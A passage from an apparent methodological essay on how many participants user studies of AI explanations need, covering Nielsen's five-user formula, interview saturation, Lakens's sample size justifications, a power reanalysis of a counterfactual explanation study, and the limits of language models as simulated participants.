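|---|---|
| 6 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 0 |

With six professionals per group, the lay study is the better guide unless the effects differ by more than half a standard deviation. Differences that large are possible. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, similar photographs had an effect of about 0.5 on general images and −0.4 on dog breeds. Unfamiliarity with the breeds probably accounts for part of the gap, though the two sets of images also differed in other ways. The table also assumes that the task is equally realistic for both groups, so it does not apply to studies that test professionals on real cases and lay people on invented ones.

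Researchers cannot measure the bias from using non-experts with a study of non-experts alone, so they have to judge from the task whether the intended users are likely to show similar effects. Some effects depend mainly on perception. Schuff and colleagues' participants misjudged highlighted words partly because of the words' length, and a lawyer reading highlighted contracts may well do the same. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people matched photographs by their similarities, which takes little technical knowledge, but the groups were too small to rule out a considerable advantage for experts.

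A lay sample is much less suitable when people have to check an explanation against what they already know. A doctor may notice that an AI model has highlighted a harmless shadow on an X-ray and reject its diagnosis. A lay participant who cannot recognise the shadow has no reason to object, so the study would miss the explanation's intended benefit. A study could also overstate the benefit, since a confident specialist may ignore a good explanation that a lay person would follow.

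## When is a small study enough, and how can it be made to tell more?

A few participants are enough to show that something can happen. If three of ten people read a display the wrong way round, no larger study will overturn the finding that some people misread it. But ten people reveal little about how common the error is, because the 95% interval for the share of people who make it runs from about 11% to 60%.

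A small study is much worse at showing that a problem does not exist. If 5% of the target population misread a display, a study of 30 participants would have a 21% chance of including none of them.

A study with only a few people can also detect a very large effect. If all four people with an explanation solve a problem and none of the four without it do, the p-value is 0.03. Peters and Carman, who criticise unjustified sample sizes elsewhere, accept that a quick study may need no justification for its sample size if it only checks whether at least some users understand an output.

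### The arithmetic of testing with five users

Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, made the best-known case for very small samples. It concerns usability tests, in which people try out a design while a researcher watches where they get stuck. If a problem affects a share L of users, the probability that at least one of n participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

Nielsen gives 31% as a typical value of L, the probability that a single participant runs into a given usability problem. With five participants, the probability that at least one runs into it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. This probability is far lower for rarer problems.

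| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

The 31% is an average from *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993), which analysed five user tests and six studies in which evaluators inspected an interface for faults. The rate ranged from 12% to 58%. It was lowest for an office software package, where the formula predicts that five users would find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen users found 145 problems in that package, and 76 of those were each found by only one user, so more probably remained.

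The formula also treats all problems as equally easy to find. Suppose half of the problems affect 52% of users and the other half affect 10%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find about 69% of the problems instead of 84%.

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst set of 10 found 80%, and the worst set of 20 found 95%. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, found that the formula held for simple counts of problems in some of their own data, but could be highly misleading once they considered how frequent and severe the problems were. For an explanation of a medical risk, the most important problem may be one that makes 2% of patients read a high risk as low, and a study with five participants would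 have about a 10% chance of revealing it.

Misunderstandings are also harder to observe than most usability problems. Someone who can't find a button usually looks stuck, but someone who misreads a heatmap may carry on confidently. Nielsen and Landauer point out that a study finds a problem only if a participant has it and the researcher notices. If 31% of people misread a display and the researcher notices half of the cases, a study with five participants has only a 57% chance of finding the problem. Asking participants what the display means, or what the model would do next, should help the researcher notice more of these cases.

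Nielsen recommends testing with five users mainly because designers can fix what they find and test again. With a budget for 15 participants, he would run three tests with five people each, and he would include at least three people from each group if the audience consists of very different groups. This is good advice for improving an explanation system, and Lincroft and colleagues used their ten philosophy students in much the same way when they added a walkthrough to PatchLens. But his argument does not support the claim that the finished system helps people, because that claim is about averages.

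### How many interviews are enough?

In interview studies, researchers often stop once they reach saturation. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) gives the example of asking people why they have a pet. If new categories of answer have stopped appearing by the twentieth interview, the researchers may decide that more interviews aren't worthwhile.

The arithmetic for interviews is the same as for usability problems. If 5% of people would mention a reason, twenty interviews have a 36% chance of missing it. A short run of interviews without anything new is even weaker evidence that no reasons are missing. If eight reasons are still missing and each person has a 5% chance of mentioning each one, three interviews in a row have about a 29% chance of producing none of them, assuming people mention them independently.

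Saturation also depends on how researchers sort the answers. A team that puts every complaint about an explanation under "confusing" will reach it sooner than a team that separates unfamiliar words, unclear colours and missing information. Lakens notes that some approaches to qualitative research do not aim for saturation. If researchers see themes as interpretations they develop rather than items they collect, the list may never be complete.

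Researchers can plan better by estimating how rare a view is and deciding how many participants they want to hear it from. They can also recruit people who are likely to differ, which is usually more efficient than random sampling. But a sample chosen for its variety can't show how common each view is. If 6 of the 12 participants in such a sample distrust an explanation, that doesn't mean half of all users do.

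### What would an honest justification for 30 participants say?

Lakens describes six ways to account for a sample size in a quantitative study. Applied to tests of explanations, they could look like this:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The study covers almost the whole target population | All the fraud analysts at one company take part |
| Limited resources | The budget pays for 30 participants |
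| Desired precision | 45 people per group give an interval of about ±5 points on the film-review test |
| Power analysis | 64 people per group give 80% power to detect an effect of 0.5 |
| Rule of thumb | Earlier studies had 15 people per group |
| No justification | The team says that it had no particular reason |

Some of these reasons are better than others, but none makes the data more informative. Lakens recalls that 15 people per group was the custom when he began his PhD in 2005, and that nobody was sure why. He thinks it is better to admit having no justification than to invent one.

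Limited resources are a legitimate reason, but Lakens asks researchers who give it to address five further points. They should say whether a later meta-analysis is likely, whether someone will make a decision regardless of how much data there is, how large an estimate must be to reach significance, how wide the confidence interval will be, and which effects the study has reasonable power to detect. For the invented film-review study, a justification along these lines could read:

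> The budget covered 30 participants, 15 in each group. With groups of this size, a difference must be at least 9 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the study has 80% power only for true differences of about 13 points or more. A benefit that large is unlikely. The analysis will therefore focus on the estimate and its 95% interval, which will extend about 9 points on either side. A non-significant result will not count as evidence that the colours make no difference. All test items and individual scores will be public so other teams can pool them with their own.

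Writing such a statement may convince a team that the study isn't worth running, and Lakens thinks this should sometimes happen.

A study with 30 participants is easier to justify when someone has to make a decision anyway. Suppose a company will release one of two displays and has no reason to favour either. Without data, it has a 50% chance of picking the better one. If it tests each display on 15 people and picks the one with the higher average score, the chance rises to about 71% when the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, and to about 91% when it is 0.5. The company will often pick the worse display when the difference is small, but those mistakes matter least. It still could not publish the result as evidence that one display is better.

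### Was the second experiment large enough?

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?*, tested whether people mistake an explanation of an AI's prediction for advice about the world. In the first experiment, 93 people on Prolific imagined helping a friend, Tom, earn a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. One group read nothing about AI. The second read that an AI had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

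Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would recommend that Tom act on each factor. The group with explanations gave higher ratings than either other group (both p < 0.001). But its ratings of how well the factors predict salary were not significantly higher than the second group's (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations led people to see correlations as causes.

They judged this experiment to be underpowered because its effect size, eta squared, was only 0.03, meaning that differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. They therefore recruited 271 participants for the second experiment. It repeated the three conditions and added three more in which people also read a note explaining that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. For the two of these groups that read about an AI, the note added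 that AI systems learn correlations.

Whether 271 people were enough depends on what the 0.03 measures. If it measures differences between people, a test of three groups needs about 315 participants for 80% power. Only 136 of the 271 were in the groups without the note, so a repeat of the original comparison had just over 40% power.

However, the 0.03 probably describes individual ratings. The 93 participants gave 837 ratings of each kind, and a common formula for eta squared gives 0.03 if the test treated all 837 as independent. In that case, the power of the repeat depends on how strongly each person's ratings were correlated. It would be about 99% with a correlation of 0.1 and about 70% with a correlation of 0.5.

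The published p-values would then be too low. With a correlation of 0.1, the main result of the first experiment would still have a p-value below 0.001, and with a correlation of 0.3 the p-value would be about 0.02. The second experiment found the same pattern, so the explanations probably did influence people's recommendations. The evidence that the note helped is weaker, because the published p-value of 0.01, from a comparison of two groups of about 45 people, would rise to around 0.05 with a correlation of 0.1.

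### Why small pilots are poor guides to sample size

Even a correctly calculated effect size from a small study is too imprecise for planning the next one. Lakens considers a design with three groups of 25 people and a true eta squared of 0.059. A pilot could easily produce an estimate of 0.01, which would suggest that the main study needs 957 participants, and many teams would give up. Teams whose pilots overestimated the effect would calculate a feasible sample size and go ahead, and most of their studies would be too small.

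Published results have a similar problem. In another of Lakens's examples, a study with 45 participants reports an eta squared of 0.176. A new study planned from that figure needs 17 people per group, but it needs 73 per group if the figure is adjusted on the assumption that journals publish only significant results.

A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions, and a larger one can give a rough idea of how widely scores vary. Researchers who don't know how large an effect to expect can use a sequential design, in which they analyse the data at points fixed in advance and stop early if the answer is clear. The significance threshold at each point has to be stricter than usual, because each analysis adds another chance of a false positive.

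### What each remedy fixes

Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their main outcome, exclusion rules and analysis before they collect data. This prevents them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. It matters in small studies because a few exclusions can change the result, as they did in the PatchLens study. Preregistration can also justify a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer participants for the same power. It doesn't otherwise improve precision, and a preregistered comparison can still be biased.

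Within-subjects designs do improve precision, but the order of the conditions can still affect the result, and the design rarely suits tests of learning.

Placebo explanations separate the effect of an explanation's information from the other effects of showing one. This matters because the explanations in the counterfactual study changed what people recommended, even though Tešić and Hahn had made up the nine factors, so they contained no findings from real salary data.

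Comparing real explanations with random ones requires a larger sample than comparing them with no explanation. Suppose coloured words raise scores on the film-review test by 6 points, of which 4 come from slower reading and 2 from the information in the colours. Researchers need about 63 people per group to detect the 6-point difference between coloured and plain text, but about 560 per group to detect the 2-point difference between real and random colours. Random colours may also mislead people, which would make the real ones look better than they are, so the study should keep the plain-text group.

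A stronger baseline is what people would use without the explanation, such as the AI's advice with a confidence score or a good article on the same subject. It stops researchers from crediting the explanation with benefits that come from the advice. The difference left to detect is usually smaller, so a fairer comparison often needs more people.

Small studies become more useful when several teams use the same task and publish all their results. If ten teams each test 15 people per group, their pooled data can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.32, compared with about 1.06 for one team. The pooled estimate is more precise if the teams use different test items. Suppose, as before, that the benefit of colours varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 15 points. The pooled estimate then has a standard error of about 3.6 points if all ten teams use the same 20 reviews, but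 about 1.8 if each team draws its own 20. The teams could still share a classifier and a scoring method, although a flaw in either would affect every study.

Repeating a study with a second population tests whether the result depends on who took part. A similar result in both is encouraging, but small studies can't measure how much the effect differs between populations. With 30 people per group in each study, the two effects would have to differ by about one standard deviation for the comparison to have 80% power. For replications, Lakens mentions Simonsohn's rule of recruiting 2.5 times as many participants as the original study, which is more useful than copying its sample size. That is usually enough to show that any effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

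The easiest remedy is for a paper to state the limits on how far its findings generalize. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed in 2017 that all empirical papers include such a statement, and Peters and Carman recommend it for studies of AI explanations. They also suggest that authors add qualifiers, such as "many people", and consider using the past tense.

Changes of wording like this help only a little, since "many people" still doesn't specify the population. In a better statement for the film-review study, the authors would say that they expect the result to hold for fluent English readers and similar reviews, that all participants were volunteers from one website, and that the study used only one classifier. Other researchers could then test the first claim and see which questions remain open. Such a statement makes the conclusion more accurate but does not strengthen the evidence, and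 it achieves little if the title still implies that explanations help people in general.

### How much could an explanation help at best?

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can estimate whether a task leaves room for an explanation to help. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, by Jessica Hullman, describes a method that she, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun propose for this. Researchers state the decision, the information available, the possible outcomes and a rule for scoring each choice. They then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would score by making the best possible use of the information.

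Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants repay their loans. Someone who approves everyone is right 80% of the time. If an ideal decision-maker who sees every application in full would be right 84% of the time, the details in the applications can improve accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Hullman calls this maximum the theoretic value of explanation. If it is small, the task is a poor one for testing explanations.

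The next step is to ask some of the intended users to make predictions without an AI. Suppose an ideal decision-maker who saw only these predictions would be right 82% of the time. The application details could then add at most 2 points to what people already know, a limit Hullman calls the potential complementary value. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, a study would need about 250 people per group to detect a 2-point gain, even if the explanation produced the full gain. A team that could recruit only 30 participants would know to look for another task.

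Researchers should run an experiment to measure the actual benefit, or behavioral value, only if both values are high. They can then compare that benefit with the maximum, since a gain of 2 points is impressive if the maximum was 3 but disappointing if it was 20.

Most explanations are calculated from the application and the model's output, so they contain no information about the applicant that isn't already in the application. An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from them, but they can still help people, who may overlook something in the application until an explanation draws attention to it. Chen and Talwalkar suggest a preliminary test in which researchers check whether adding an explanation improves a machine-learning model's predictions. This test can miss explanations that would help a person, because a model that already makes good use of the application may gain nothing from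 them.

The calculation requires cases with known outcomes, and researchers can overestimate the maximum if they fit the ideal decision-maker too closely to a small set of cases. A high maximum also doesn't show that people will come close to it. The method suits decisions with a clear score better than other uses of explanations, such as letting a rejected loan applicant judge whether the lender treated them fairly.

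### Language models as simulated participants

Answers from a language model can't replace answers from people, even if a team with little money could collect 10,000 of them overnight. The confidence interval would be very narrow, but only for the effect on the model. If an explanation improves the model's results by 0.4 standard deviations and people's by 0.1, more simulated answers only bring the estimate closer to 0.4.

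Ten thousand answers from one language model also resemble many answers from one participant. By the formula for repeated answers, if the correlation between any two is 0.1, all ten thousand give no more information than 10 independent answers. Researchers can get more varied answers by telling the model to play a nurse, a student or a pensioner. But that variation reflects how the model portrays such people, and researchers can check the portrayal only with data from real people in those groups.

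In the 2026 experiments by Poché and colleagues, language models hardly needed the explanations to predict a classifier's outputs. A person who doesn't know the task might depend on them much more. Simulating users with language models can also miss errors of human perception, such as the influence of word length that Schuff and colleagues found. A language model that receives the importance scores as numbers could not reveal this problem, because it is not given the colours that people see.

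Researchers could check the simulation against people, but a small study is a weak check. With 30 people per group, the measured human effect has a standard error of 0.26, so a simulated effect of 0.4 would be compatible with a human effect anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. Showing that the two agree closely takes hundreds of people, which means collecting most of the human data the team wanted to avoid collecting. The result may also not hold for a different explanation or a newer language model.

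Researchers can make a human study somewhat more precise by simulating each participant's answers from background information collected before the experiment, then using the simulated answers to adjust that person's score. If simulated and real scores have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment improves precision about as much as adding a third more participants. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups valid even when the simulation is poor, because the estimate still comes from people.

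Language models are probably most useful before recruitment. They can help find ambiguous questions, and they can show that a test can be passed without reading the explanation, as in the experiments by Poché and colleagues. A team that fixes such a flaw before recruiting will learn more from its 30 participants.
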